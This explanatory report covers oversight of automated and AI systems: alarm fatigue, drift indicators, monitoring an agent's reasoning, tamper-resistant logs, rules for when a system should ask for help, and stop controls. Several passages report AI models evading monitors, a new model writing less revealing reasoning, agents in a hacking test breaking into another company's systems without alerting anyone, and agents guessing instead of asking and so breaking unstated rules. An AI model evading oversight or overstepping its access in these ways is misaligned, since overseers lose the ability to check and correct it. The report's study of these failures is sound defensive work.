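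A threshold that suits one hospital may not suit another. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined one sepsis prediction program in 227,091 hospital stays across four health systems. The program's performance varied considerably between institutions, and the study recommends that each one test the program on its own patients.

A second check can remove many false alarms. The classifier in Anthropic's coding agent first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, which wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. It then examines the flagged actions more carefully. This reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, because the second stage cleared some actions that the first had correctly flagged. In the example of 100,000 actions, these rates would give about 480 alarms, 17% of them real.

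The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The rate also depends on which cases the test includes. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test that used deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cleaning up old files without specifying which. The system missed 81% of harmful actions and wrongly flagged 19.8% of harmless ones. This account is secondhand, and another AI model did most of the labelling, but ambiguity still seems to be a weakness. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

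### Alarm fatigue

People become less responsive to alarms as false ones accumulate, which is known as alarm fatigue. This effect is left out of the arithmetic, which is based on people checking every alarm with the same care.

Drew and colleagues counted 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Nurse researchers examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. One patient accounted for 45% of them. That patient's heartbeat was too weak in some electrode signals for the software to detect, although another electrode picked it up clearly.

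Many of the true alarms did not require treatment either. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, and 502 were true. Of these, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment. The alarms for these 12 life-threatening episodes sounded the same as the thousands of others.

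The study covers one hospital in 2013, and its researchers checked only alarms, so it can't show how many dangerous rhythms the monitors missed. But the share of false alarms does not seem unusual. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, reports that as many as 85–99% of intensive care alarms are false or clinically insignificant. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to one hospital patient's death, which the American press reported in 2010. The patient's monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them.

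Waiting before sounding an alarm can reduce false alarms. One of the San Francisco units had an alarm for a change in the heart's electrical signal that indicates a poor blood supply only if it lasts at least a minute. Of 6,196 such alarms, 91% lasted less than a minute. A one-minute delay would have removed nearly all of them, but it would also have left a minute less to prevent harm in the remaining cases.

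Requests for permission can have the same effect as alarms. In an experiment Anthropic reported in August 2026, a research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent, which asked them to approve its commands. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

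Anthropic sells the agent and published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs, and they might have been more careful with their own files. But the artificial environment would not easily explain why their performance fell as the session went on.

### Slow changes, and early and late indicators

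Some faults, such as the overestimates from the lender's loan-scoring model, become visible only across many cases. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for NIST, the American standards agency. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, they list detecting drift, a slow change in a system's inputs or performance, among the unsolved difficulties, along with collecting logs from systems whose parts run in many places.

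Inputs are the quickest thing to compare. Suppose 10% of applicants were self-employed when a lender tested its model, and 25% are now. The lender can see this change on the day the applications arrive. It can set a threshold based on how much the share varied in months when the model was working well. But a change in inputs does not always make a model worse. A model can also fail while its inputs look the same, such as when interest rates rise and similar applicants become less able to repay.

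Complaint rates measure results more directly, though random variation makes small changes hard to see. Suppose a company makes 1,000 automated decisions a week and 1% normally lead to a complaint. It would expect ten complaints a week, and an alarm set at 20 or more would sound falsely about once in six years. If the complaint rate rises by half, to 1.5%, that alarm has about a one-in-eight chance of sounding in any given week. Counting over four weeks, with a threshold chosen in the same way, gives a better than even chance of detecting the change, but the company has to wait a month for each result. Complaints also miss people who do not know that a system made a mistake about them.

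Override rates show how often people reject or correct a system's output. A rise may mean that the system has got worse or that a stricter reviewer has started work, while a fall may only mean that people have stopped checking. Anthropic found that users rejected only 3% of requests to approve individual actions but 39% of the agent's proposed plans. Most single actions are probably safe, which would explain some of the difference, but the 3% is not a reliable estimate of the agent's error rate. An organisation can insert known errors, as in the experiment with the testers, to measure how many its reviewers notice.

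Some of these measurements are leading indicators, which change before harm occurs, and others are lagging indicators, which measure harm that has already happened. For the lender, a new mix of applicants is a leading indicator and unpaid loans are a lagging one. For a delivery robot, emergency stops might be a leading indicator and collisions a lagging one.

Leading indicators allow time to intervene, but someone has to show that they predict harm. For example, a robot might make more emergency stops because it has become better at detecting pedestrians. Lagging indicators are more certain and are needed to check the leading ones, but they are enough on their own only where an organisation can tolerate some losses before it acts.

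### Setting the threshold before the event

After an accident, it is easy to find a measurement that looks like a warning. Suppose a company tracks 20 independent indicators, each of which crosses its threshold by chance in 5% of ordinary weeks. At least one will cross in 64% of those weeks. An investigator who looks back at the week of an accident will therefore probably find a warning, even if none of the indicators is connected to accidents. If the investigator can also choose the thresholds afterwards, they are almost certain to find one.

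To show that it set a threshold before an accident, an organisation needs a dated record of what it measures, over what period, what value triggers the alarm and what staff should then do. Someone outside the team should hold a copy. The organisation also has to record every alarm, including false ones, and each change to the threshold with the reason for it. Otherwise, it could present the one alarm that preceded an accident and leave out 50 false ones.

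*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* reports how researchers tested a sepsis alert against goals they had set in advance. An earlier alert in their emergency department had raised so many false alarms that staff stopped paying attention to it. They wanted the new one to detect 80% of cases with a false-positive rate of about 7.2%. The threshold they chose gave a lower false-positive rate than the target but detected only 76% of cases. If they had set the goals afterwards, they could have described the same result as a complete success.

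It also helps to test a threshold on cases that weren't used to set it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier in Anthropic's coding agent with simulated attacks and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo tested it on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic reports that, on this set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version caught. The improvement therefore extended to attacks that hadn't been used to make it.

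### How far an agent's written reasoning can be trusted

Many AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text can reveal a problem before any action does, for example if an agent writes that it plans to skip a safety test. On difficult tasks, a model may need the written steps to reach its answer, which makes it harder for the model to leave out the important ones.

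*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring the legibility and coverage of a model's written reasoning. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Another language model grades both, so developers can run the test cheaply before releasing a model.

This indicator can be more useful for one model than for the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what the reasoning contained. It sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI says that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests of this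 kind, but the model's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decline in monitorability on OpenAI's standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decline "substantial".

In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI presents this as evidence that Astra behaves better, which may be right. But to the extent that the monitor relied on written reasoning, some of the drop could also come from Astra's reasoning revealing less.

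Future models may write down less of their reasoning. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts feared that other companies would copy and extend a design reportedly used in Astra, in which a model runs its internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly. They worried less about Astra than about later models whose reasoning people could not read at all. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that developers cannot yet base a strong safety argument on monitoring a model's written reasoning. They would first have to keep that reasoning readable or find a way to translate it, and also establish what harm a model could do without writing any reasoning down.

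The classifier in Anthropic's coding agent uses only the user's messages and the agent's attempted actions as input. It excludes the agent's reasoning so that the agent's explanations cannot cause it to classify a dangerous action as safe. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and tool results to the input, the classifier performed worse on a test set of dangerous actions. Anthropic regards monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary, since a harmful plan may show up in the reasoning before any single action looks wrong.

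An operator who reads in an agent's reasoning that it intends to do something harmful has good reason to stop it. Reasoning that looks harmless is much weaker evidence that the agent is safe, and operators should not relax their checks on the agent's actions because of it.

### Records that the system can alter

Most of these measurements depend on logs, and a log is weak evidence if the system it describes can change it. An empty error log may mean that no errors occurred or that something deleted the entries. An agent asked to free up disk space might delete old logs without intending to deceive anyone, and a fault that stops a robot may also stop it from recording. The default rules for Anthropic's classifier block attempts to disable logging, along with other actions that would make a system harder to monitor.

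It is safer to send each log entry immediately to a separate computer, where the agent's account can add entries but not edit or delete them. Each entry can also include a code calculated from the previous entry, so that if someone changes an entry later, it no longer matches the codes that follow. Someone outside the system should keep copies of the codes, because anyone who can rewrite the whole log could recalculate them.

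Protecting a log prevents later changes, but an entry can be wrong from the start. In a pilot study, Drew and colleagues found that the patient numbers staff had typed into bedside monitors were unreliable, so they matched recordings to patients using the hospital's separate records of who had been in which bed. Similarly, a bank's list of payments is better evidence of what an agent spent than the agent's own report, even if that report is stored securely.

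## How can a system tell that it needs help and ask for it?

An operator who supervises ten robots cannot watch all of them closely, so it helps if a robot can detect that it may be about to make a mistake and call for help. **Deferral** is when a system hands a case or decision to a person instead of acting itself. A system that defers too rarely makes mistakes that a person would have prevented, but deferring too often uses up the time the system was meant to save, and people may stop reading its requests carefully.

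### When a question is worth its cost

The usual starting point is a rule that Chow published in 1970 for programs that sort things into categories. It gives such a program a **reject option**, which means that the program may decline to answer and pass the case on. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) explains that the rule needs a cost for a correct answer (usually zero), a cost for a wrong one, and a cost for declining that lies between the two. If the person who receives the case is always right, the program should ask when:

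**probability of an error × cost of an error > cost of help**

Suppose a program pays a company's invoices. A wrong payment costs the company €50 on average, and a clerk's check costs €2. The program should ask the clerk to check an invoice whenever its chance of being wrong is above 2/50, or 4%. Paying an invoice with a 3% risk of error without a check has an expected cost of €1.50, which is less than the €2 for a check.

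Clerks make mistakes too. If the clerk is wrong 3% of the time, each check costs €2 plus 3% of €50, or €3.50, and the threshold rises to 7%. Suppose that, out of 1,000 invoices, the program has a 1% chance of error on each of 800, 5% on each of 150 and 30% on each of the other 50.

| When the program asks | Checks | Expected errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 30.5 | €1,525 |
| Always | 1,000 | 30 | €3,500 |
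| Above 4% | 200 | 14 | €1,100 |
| Above 7% | 50 | 17 | €950 |

The 7% threshold lets through three more errors than the 4% threshold but requires 150 fewer checks. Sending every invoice to the clerk costs the most and prevents almost no errors, because on most invoices the clerk is more likely to be wrong than the program.

The cost of help can vary from case to case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a separate cost for each case. A check that costs €2 at noon costs more at three in the morning, when somebody has to get out of bed. The cost also includes waiting. If a delivery robot is blocking a road crossing, the cost of asking for help rises every minute until an operator answers.

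A program can follow the rule without an exact estimate of its chance of being right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers, where asking for help is a fifth as bad as making an error. The program should answer yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, answer no if it is below 20%, and ask for help in between. It should answer yes at both 88% and 96%, so it doesn't need to distinguish between them.

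A system's confidence estimate has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when a program estimates its confidence from data, because the estimates are inexact. Programs normally do this in practice, so developers should choose the threshold as they would for an alarm, by comparing several thresholds on cases with known answers.

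### When the person would do better

The invoice example assumes that the clerk is equally reliable on every invoice. **Learning to defer** drops this assumption. Developers train the system on people's past decisions as well as the correct answers, so that it estimates both its own chance of error and the person's.

Say the program is wrong on 10% of handwritten invoices and 10% of invoices in foreign currencies, while the clerk is wrong on 2% of the handwritten ones and 15% of the foreign ones. The expected cost of paying either kind automatically is €5. Asking about a handwritten invoice costs €2 plus 2% of €50, or €3, so the program should ask. Asking about a foreign invoice costs €9.50, so the program should pay it. A program that based this choice only on its own confidence would treat both kinds the same way.

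The method needs records of what people decided on similar cases, preferably the same people who will answer the questions. Those records go out of date when a new clerk starts. They can also be misleading if the workload changes, because people tend to check less carefully after many requests, as Anthropic's paid testers did. A system trained on the decisions of clerks who saw ten cases a day may therefore overestimate how well those clerks would handle a hundred.

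### Recognising an unfamiliar case

All these rules depend on an estimate of how likely the system is to be wrong. The easiest estimate to obtain is the model's own confidence, since many models assign a probability to each possible answer. Confidence is **calibrated** if it matches the results, so that 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. Developers can check this on past cases, and if answers given with 90% confidence were right only 75% of the time, they can lower the figure.

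The adjustment applies only to cases like those used to make it. For example, a model that recognises ten products in photographs has to divide 100% among those ten even when a photograph shows an eleventh. If the new product has the same red cap as one of the ten, the model may give the wrong answer with 99% confidence, and no operator will be alerted. The most serious weakness of confidence as a signal is that it can fail on cases for which the system has no experience.

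Another approach is to train several models on different samples of the data and compare their outputs. The models learn much the same thing about familiar cases, but they often give different answers on unfamiliar ones, where nothing in the data made them agree. However, models with similar data and designs can also all be wrong in the same way. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) tried a version of this approach in *Robots That Ask For Help*, putting the same question to one language model 20 times with different examples in the prompt. In some scenarios the model never chose the right action, so the estimated probability of that action was zero. The method also needed 20 times as much computation.

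Developers can also measure how far a new input is from anything in the training data. This does not rely on the model's confidence, but it requires a sensible definition of distance. For example, a pavement covered in autumn leaves may be safe but look very different from a delivery robot's training images. A glass bus shelter in dull light may look much like the empty pavements the robot has seen thousands of times, even though the robot could hit it.

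### A robot that requests a takeover

A familiar situation can still be difficult. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot moving an eating utensil close to a person's mouth. The robot may have done this many times, but it has little room for error. The method therefore makes a robot ask for help when a situation is either novel or risky.

ThriftyDAgger is designed for robots that learn by imitation. A person first demonstrates the task, then takes over at difficult moments while the robot practises, and the robot learns from these corrections. Usually the person has to watch constantly to know when to take over, but with ThriftyDAgger the robot asks them to.

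To measure novelty, the researchers train several versions of the robot's control program on different samples of the demonstrations and calculate how much the versions' proposed movements differ. To measure risk, they train another model to estimate the robot's chance of completing the task from its current position, then subtract that chance from one. The method uses the risk estimate only in familiar situations, because the estimate is unreliable far from its training data.

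The person chooses how often the robot may interrupt them, for example in 1% of time steps. The program looks back at every situation the robot has been in and sets each threshold at the level that only the highest 1% of scores exceeded. In the main experiment, novelty then triggered a request in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%.

The person keeps control until the robot's proposed movements are close to the person's own and the risk has fallen below its usual level. This condition is stricter than the one for asking for help. If the two were the same, control might pass back and forth every few seconds.

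In a simulation, a robot had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg:

| Who decided when to take over in training | Success without help afterwards | Success with help afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (demonstrations only) | 24 of 100 | Not tested |
| The person, watching constantly | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| The robot, using risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| The robot, using novelty only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
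| The robot, using both | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

The two measures together worked clearly better than either alone. The result of 20 out of 20 is less conclusive than it looks, since a robot with a true success rate of about 85% could also achieve it with a little luck. The researchers repeated the test with a real surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs. It succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts by itself and in 15 of 15 with help.

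In a test of ThriftyDAgger, a method that lets robots request help, ten people supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. The robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and the players found 33 pairs of cards, compared with 5.1 tasks and 21 pairs with an earlier method of requesting help. When participants had to watch all three robots and decide for themselves when to step in, the robots also completed 5.1 tasks, even though participants didn't have to play the game. The study was small and mistakes had no consequences, but it supports the idea that a well-timed request can work better than constant watching.

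Unlike Chow's rule, a limit on interruptions is based on how much time the person has, not on how much harm an error would do. Suppose a company moves its robots to a building where 5% of moments are dangerous, then recalculates the thresholds to keep requests for help at 1% of moments. The robots will handle most of the dangerous moments alone. If requests rise after such a move, the company should add operators or withdraw the robots until it knows why.

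### Asking when several actions are plausible

A robot can also need help because its instructions are unclear. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a person tells a kitchen robot to place the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A language model plans the robot's actions, and the researchers' system, KnowNo, decides whether the robot should ask for help.

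In KnowNo, a language model writes four possible actions for a robot. The program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", then gives all five to the model as a lettered multiple-choice question. The probability the model assigns to each letter is that action's score. KnowNo keeps every action whose score reaches a threshold. If only one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot asks a person to choose among those that remain.

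The threshold comes from a statistical method called **conformal prediction**. The researchers collected a calibration set of 400 scenarios and labelled the right action in each. They recorded the score that the model had given to every right action and put these scores in order, from highest to lowest. For *N* scenarios and an acceptable failure rate *ε*, the threshold is the score at this position in the list:

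**position = (*N* + 1) × (1 − *ε*), rounded up**

With 400 scenarios and a failure rate of 15%, this gives 401 × 0.85, which rounds up to 341. If a new scenario comes from the same source as the others, its right action is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 401st, so the chance that it scores at least as high as the 341st is at least 341/401, or just over 85%. Ren and colleagues made the threshold slightly stricter to allow for an unlucky choice of calibration scenarios.

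Suppose the 341st score is 0.12, so the robot considers only actions that score at least that much. For the unclear instruction, the model gives the plastic bowl 0.52, the metal bowl 0.35, and every other action 0.06 or less. Two actions remain, so the robot asks which bowl to use. If the person had mentioned the plastic bowl, that action might have scored 0.91, and the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

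The calculation works even if the model's scores are poor. A weak model gives many right actions in the calibration set a low score. This lowers the threshold, so more actions remain and the robot asks for help more often. In tests, GPT-3.5 favoured the letters D and E regardless of the question. Its plans still met the 85% target in the kitchen scenarios, but it needed help in 86% of scenarios, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2.

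A task with several steps fails if any one step is wrong, and each step affects what the robot encounters next. For such tasks, the calibration set consists of whole sequences of steps, and each sequence's score is the lowest score that any of its correct actions received.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots using PaLM 2:

| | Sorting food on a table | Kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 75% | 85% |
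| Correct plans without help | 41% | 62% |
| Correct plans with KnowNo | 76% | 87% |
| Completed tasks with KnowNo | 74% | 76% |
| Trials in which the robot asked | 92% | 67% |

Both robots met the target for correct plans. In the kitchen, only 76% of tasks succeeded, because the robot sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee covers the choice of action, not its execution. The robots also asked for help very often, though the researchers had deliberately made the instructions ambiguous. A simpler method that used the same scores without calibration needed help in 81% of kitchen trials to plan equally well.

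Both language models are several generations old, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. The method is still relevant because it works with any model that can score its options, and it takes little preparation. Labelling 400 single-step examples took about an hour and a half.

### Why the guarantee weakens when help matters most

The 85% is an average over all scenarios. Suppose 90% of a robot's tasks are ordinary and 10% are unusual, and the right action passes the threshold in 90% of the ordinary tasks but only 40% of the unusual ones. The average is 85%, so the robot meets its target while failing most of the unusual tasks.

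Now the company moves the robot to a home where half of the tasks are unusual. The robot and its threshold are the same, but the right action now passes the threshold in only 65% of tasks. The calculation assumed that new scenarios would come from the same source as the calibration set, so this distribution shift removes the guarantee at a time when the robot needs more help.

The operator may not notice when the right action falls below the robot's confidence threshold. If several wrong actions remain above the threshold, the robot still asks for help, and the operator can stop it. But if only one wrong action remains, the robot carries it out without asking. Fewer requests could therefore mean that the robot has become more competent or that it is confidently making mistakes.

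More recent robots have the same difficulty. Many use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions directly into movements. *SAFECAST* (2026) notes that these models remain sensitive to changes in the robot's surroundings, but developers generally calibrate failure detectors under the original conditions. It studies whether deliberately altered scenes can make a detector more robust. Any such method depends on how well the altered scenes match what the robot later encounters.

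An organisation can reduce the problem by labelling a new calibration set at each site before letting the robot work unattended, and by requiring the robot to ask for help whenever it leaves its operating limits, however confident it is. Neither measure helps with a change that nobody expected and no sensor detects, so outside checks on the system are still necessary.

KnowNo's guarantee also depends on the person always giving the right answer. If the robot asks in 67% of trials and the person chooses wrongly 3% of the time, about two more tasks in every hundred will fail.

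### Whether AI agents ask about incomplete instructions

AI agents often receive unclear instructions, and several tests from 2026 examine how they respond. The largest, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), used seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting file permissions and transcribing audio. One version was complete, and in the other six the goal, the context or the rules were either ambiguous or missing. For example, a request to count the lines in a file became a request for a suitable summary in one version, while another named the file without specifying what to do with it.

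The study tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work). Three attempts at every combination made 20,160 runs. A run counted as a success only if the agent finished the task and obeyed the rules in the complete version.

| Instructions | Finished | Succeeded | Estimated success if the user had answered |
|---|---|---|---|
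| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

On average, agents asked a question in 8.5% to 10.7% of the runs with incomplete instructions in three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% in the fourth. Nobody answered, so a run in which an agent stopped to wait for a reply usually counted as unfinished. The last column replaces the result of each run that contained a question with the same model and harness's average on the complete instructions. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the answer supplies everything that was missing.

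The last two rows are the most worrying. An agent that doesn't know its goal often gets stuck, which at least alerts the user, but one that doesn't know the rules finishes the job as usual and breaks them. Answering the agents' questions would have changed little, since they rarely asked about rules. The score of zero partly reflects the test, which judged agents by rules they hadn't been told. But some of those rules protected things like login credentials, and a careful human assistant might well have asked before using them. Huang and colleagues advise users to state first which actions and data are off limits.

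Models also differ in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models a tool for questioning the user and ran each through 100 sessions of simulated office work with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the ranking may no longer hold. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the work, and Claude asked its first halfway through. By then, an agent may have done a lot of work that the answer makes useless.

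Asking many questions isn't good in itself, since an agent can ask about things it could easily look up. The tasks in that study came from *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark that measures how much an agent's results improve per question. This measure can distinguish an agent that asks one useful question from one that asks six pointless ones. The benchmark also varies how burdensome the agent thinks a question is.

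### How training can discourage questions

Agents may guess instead of asking partly because of how developers reward them during training. Suppose an agent earns one point for finishing a task and nothing otherwise. A user asks it to delete "the old report", and two reports fit that description. If the agent guesses, it earns half a point on average. If it asks and nobody in the training environment can answer, it can't finish the task and earns nothing. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns more points on average than a question, so this kind of training makes guessing more common.

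The same reward also treats deleting the wrong report as no worse than stopping to ask. A developer could use Chow's penalties instead, with 0 points for a correct result, −50 for a wrong one and −2 for a question. An agent that maximises this score will ask when its chance of error is above 4%. Without a penalty for questions, the agent will learn to ask about everything. The training environment also needs a real or simulated user who can answer, as in *LHAW*, so that the agent can finish the task.

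None of these tests measures how much of the agents' silence comes from training. *AM-Bench* suggests that the software around the model also matters, because the same five models asked for help far more often in one harness than in the others. A company may therefore be able to get its agents to ask more often by changing the harness, without retraining the model.

### What a useful request contains

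An agent also needs a way to reach someone. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An AI-run search of about 1,300 transcripts for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people, none of which led to an alert. A clearly labelled tool for contacting a named person would at least give agents a way to send one.

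The request itself should let that person decide quickly. If the invoice program only asks whether it should continue, the clerk has to open the invoice and work out what is wrong. A better request would be:

> Invoice 4417 from Hartmann, for €8,200, gives a different bank account from the supplier's last 14 invoices. Should I pay the new account, pay the old account, hold the payment, or do something else? The payment is due at 17:00. If nobody answers by 16:30, the payment will stay on hold and incur a €40 late fee.

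The first sentence describes the situation and what is unusual about it. It should link to the invoices so that the clerk can check the facts without relying on the program's description. The program could also recommend an answer, but a busy clerk may then accept it without checking it.

The options should be different enough for the choice to matter. KnowNo produces such a list automatically by showing only the actions that remain plausible. The open option also matters because every listed action may be wrong. Here the clerk should probably phone the supplier on a number from an old invoice, in case the new account belongs to a fraudster.

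The deadline for a reply depends on how soon the harm would occur. It has to leave enough time to carry out the answer, which is why the program needs a reply half an hour before the payment is due. If only a few seconds remain, the system should go straight to its fallback and inform the operator at the same time.

The default is what the system does if nobody answers, and it should be the option that does the least damage if it is wrong. The payment should be held by default, because wrongly holding it costs €40, while wrongly sending it could cost €8,200. Acting can be safer than doing nothing, as when a robot is halfway across a road and the way to the nearest kerb is clear. But going ahead by default is dangerous when the action is irreversible, because a request the operator never saw is treated as approved.

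A system should also ask before it starts the work that depends on the answer, as Huang and colleagues recommend. An agent that finds three gaps in its instructions can ask about all of them in one message at the start, so that it interrupts the user only once. It should save each answer and what the answer covered. If the clerk confirms Hartmann's new account, the program need not ask about that account next month, but it should ask again if the account number changes.

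## Which controls let a person stop, correct or replace the system?

If the clerk decides to hold the payment to Hartmann, there must be a way to stop the program from sending it. Most systems give people several controls for this, from correcting a single draft to shutting the system down completely. The table lists them from mildest to strongest for an AI agent that drafts a company's payments, sends them to the bank and emails the suppliers.

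| Lever | What it stops | What continues | What people must repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an output | The wrong amount in one draft | The agent, with the same fault | Other drafts with the same error |
| Reject an action | One proposed payment | Work on other invoices | The invoice, which is still unpaid |
| Pause | New steps | Payments already sent, and suppliers' deadlines | Information that went out of date during the pause |
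| Redirect | The current plan | The agent, on a new plan | Work left half done under the old plan |
| Take manual control | The agent's part in one job | Its other jobs | The agent's record of what the person did |
| Narrow permissions | Payments above €500, for example | Reading, drafting and small payments | A backlog of large payments |
| Revoke credentials | New logins to the bank | Possibly sessions that are already open | Other programs that used the same login |
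| Cut network access | All new contact with the outside | Calculations on the agent's own computer, and payments scheduled at the bank | Requests whose outcome nobody knows |
| Restore an earlier version | Faults that came with the update | Faults that the old version also had | Records the faulty version wrote |
| Shut down | The agent | The bank, the suppliers and any other copy of the agent | Everything unfinished, which staff now have to do |

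The order is approximate. If an agent can do nothing without one particular login, revoking it has almost the same effect as a shutdown.

Herrmann separates pausing and redirecting a system from an emergency stop because they leave it able to carry on. Pausing and redirecting require an interface that shows people what the system is doing and which interventions are possible, and lets them start, finish and undo each one easily. If a self-parking car is about to roll onto the soil around a tree, for example, the driver could tell it to turn farther from the tree this time. Without that option, Herrmann suggests, the driver could stand in front of the tree so that the car's sensors detect an obstacle and the car turns sooner.

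After a takeover, the system needs a record of what the person did. If the clerk pays Hartmann by hand while the agent is paused, and the agent resumes with its old list of unpaid invoices, it will pay Hartmann again.

Narrowing permissions is harder if the software controls only whether an agent has a tool. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, argues that common agent frameworks, the software on which developers build agents, have this flaw by default. An agent that needs to pay invoices then gets a payment tool it can use for any amount and recipient. A company can narrow this agent's permissions only if another part of the system checks each payment against a limit or a list of suppliers.

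Revoking credentials is a convenient way to stop an agent if each agent has its own. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert, interviewed for IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, advises companies to list all their agents and give each one an identity, so that staff can limit or revoke its access to particular resources. If ten agents share an employee's login, revoking it stops all ten and locks out the employee. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, another security company, recommends credentials that expire. If an agent's access lasts 15 minutes and only a person or a separate program can renew it, an agent that nobody can reach will lose its access within 15 minutes.

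Using a strong control can also disable milder ones. For example, cutting a delivery robot's network connection leaves the operator without video or joystick control, so the robot has to rely on its fallback behavior.

A control may also affect more people than the problem requires. In June 2026, a method of bypassing the safeguards on two Anthropic models prompted the US government to order the company to bar foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). It restored access in stages and finished on 1 July, after training a classifier to block the bypass method.

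### What a stop cannot recall

Suppose the payment agent instructs the bank to pay €8,200, and the clerk shuts the agent down two seconds later. The agent sends no more instructions, but the bank will still carry out the one it has. The clerk has to ask the bank to cancel the payment or, if the money has already gone, ask the recipient to return it.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) defines the **commit point** as the moment after which a program can no longer take back an action by itself. For an email, this is when the program hands it over for delivery. A control that acts on the agent can prevent an action only before this point. Afterwards, people have to repair the result through the bank, the email recipient or whoever else now controls it.

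Sometimes it is unclear whether an action has passed the commit point. If the clerk stops the agent after it has sent the instruction but before the bank has confirmed it, the log shows an attempt with no result. Restarting the agent immediately could make it send the instruction again, so somebody should check the bank's records first.

### Gates that check an action first

An approval gate avoids most of these repairs because it acts before the commit point. A gate can also apply a rule without asking a person. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a gate is a small program that checks which tool the agent has requested, the details of the request and the current state of the database, then returns "allow" or "reject". It uses no language model, so the same request with the database in the same state always gets the same answer. If the gate rejects an action, the agent receives the reason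 and can make a new plan.

The researchers used four such gates together. Most of the increase in tasks the agent completed correctly came from one gate, which checked whether a cancellation was permitted. The other three enforced more of the organisation's rules but added little to that increase. A company may therefore get much of the benefit from a few well-chosen rules.

If one of these gates crashes, the agent's action goes ahead. Engineers call this failing open, and it keeps a faulty gate from blocking legitimate work. A gate that fails closed blocks the action instead. Failing open may be acceptable for a program that files documents, since a clerk can later move any that were misfiled, but a gate for large payments should fail closed.

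### Actions that ran while approval was pending

People who use an approval gate, a cancel button or a time limit generally assume that nothing more will happen once it takes effect. Khan, an independent researcher, tested this assumption in *Stop Means Stop*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. The tests covered six widely used open-source agent frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The first tests used small programs without a language model, so any failure had to come from the framework.

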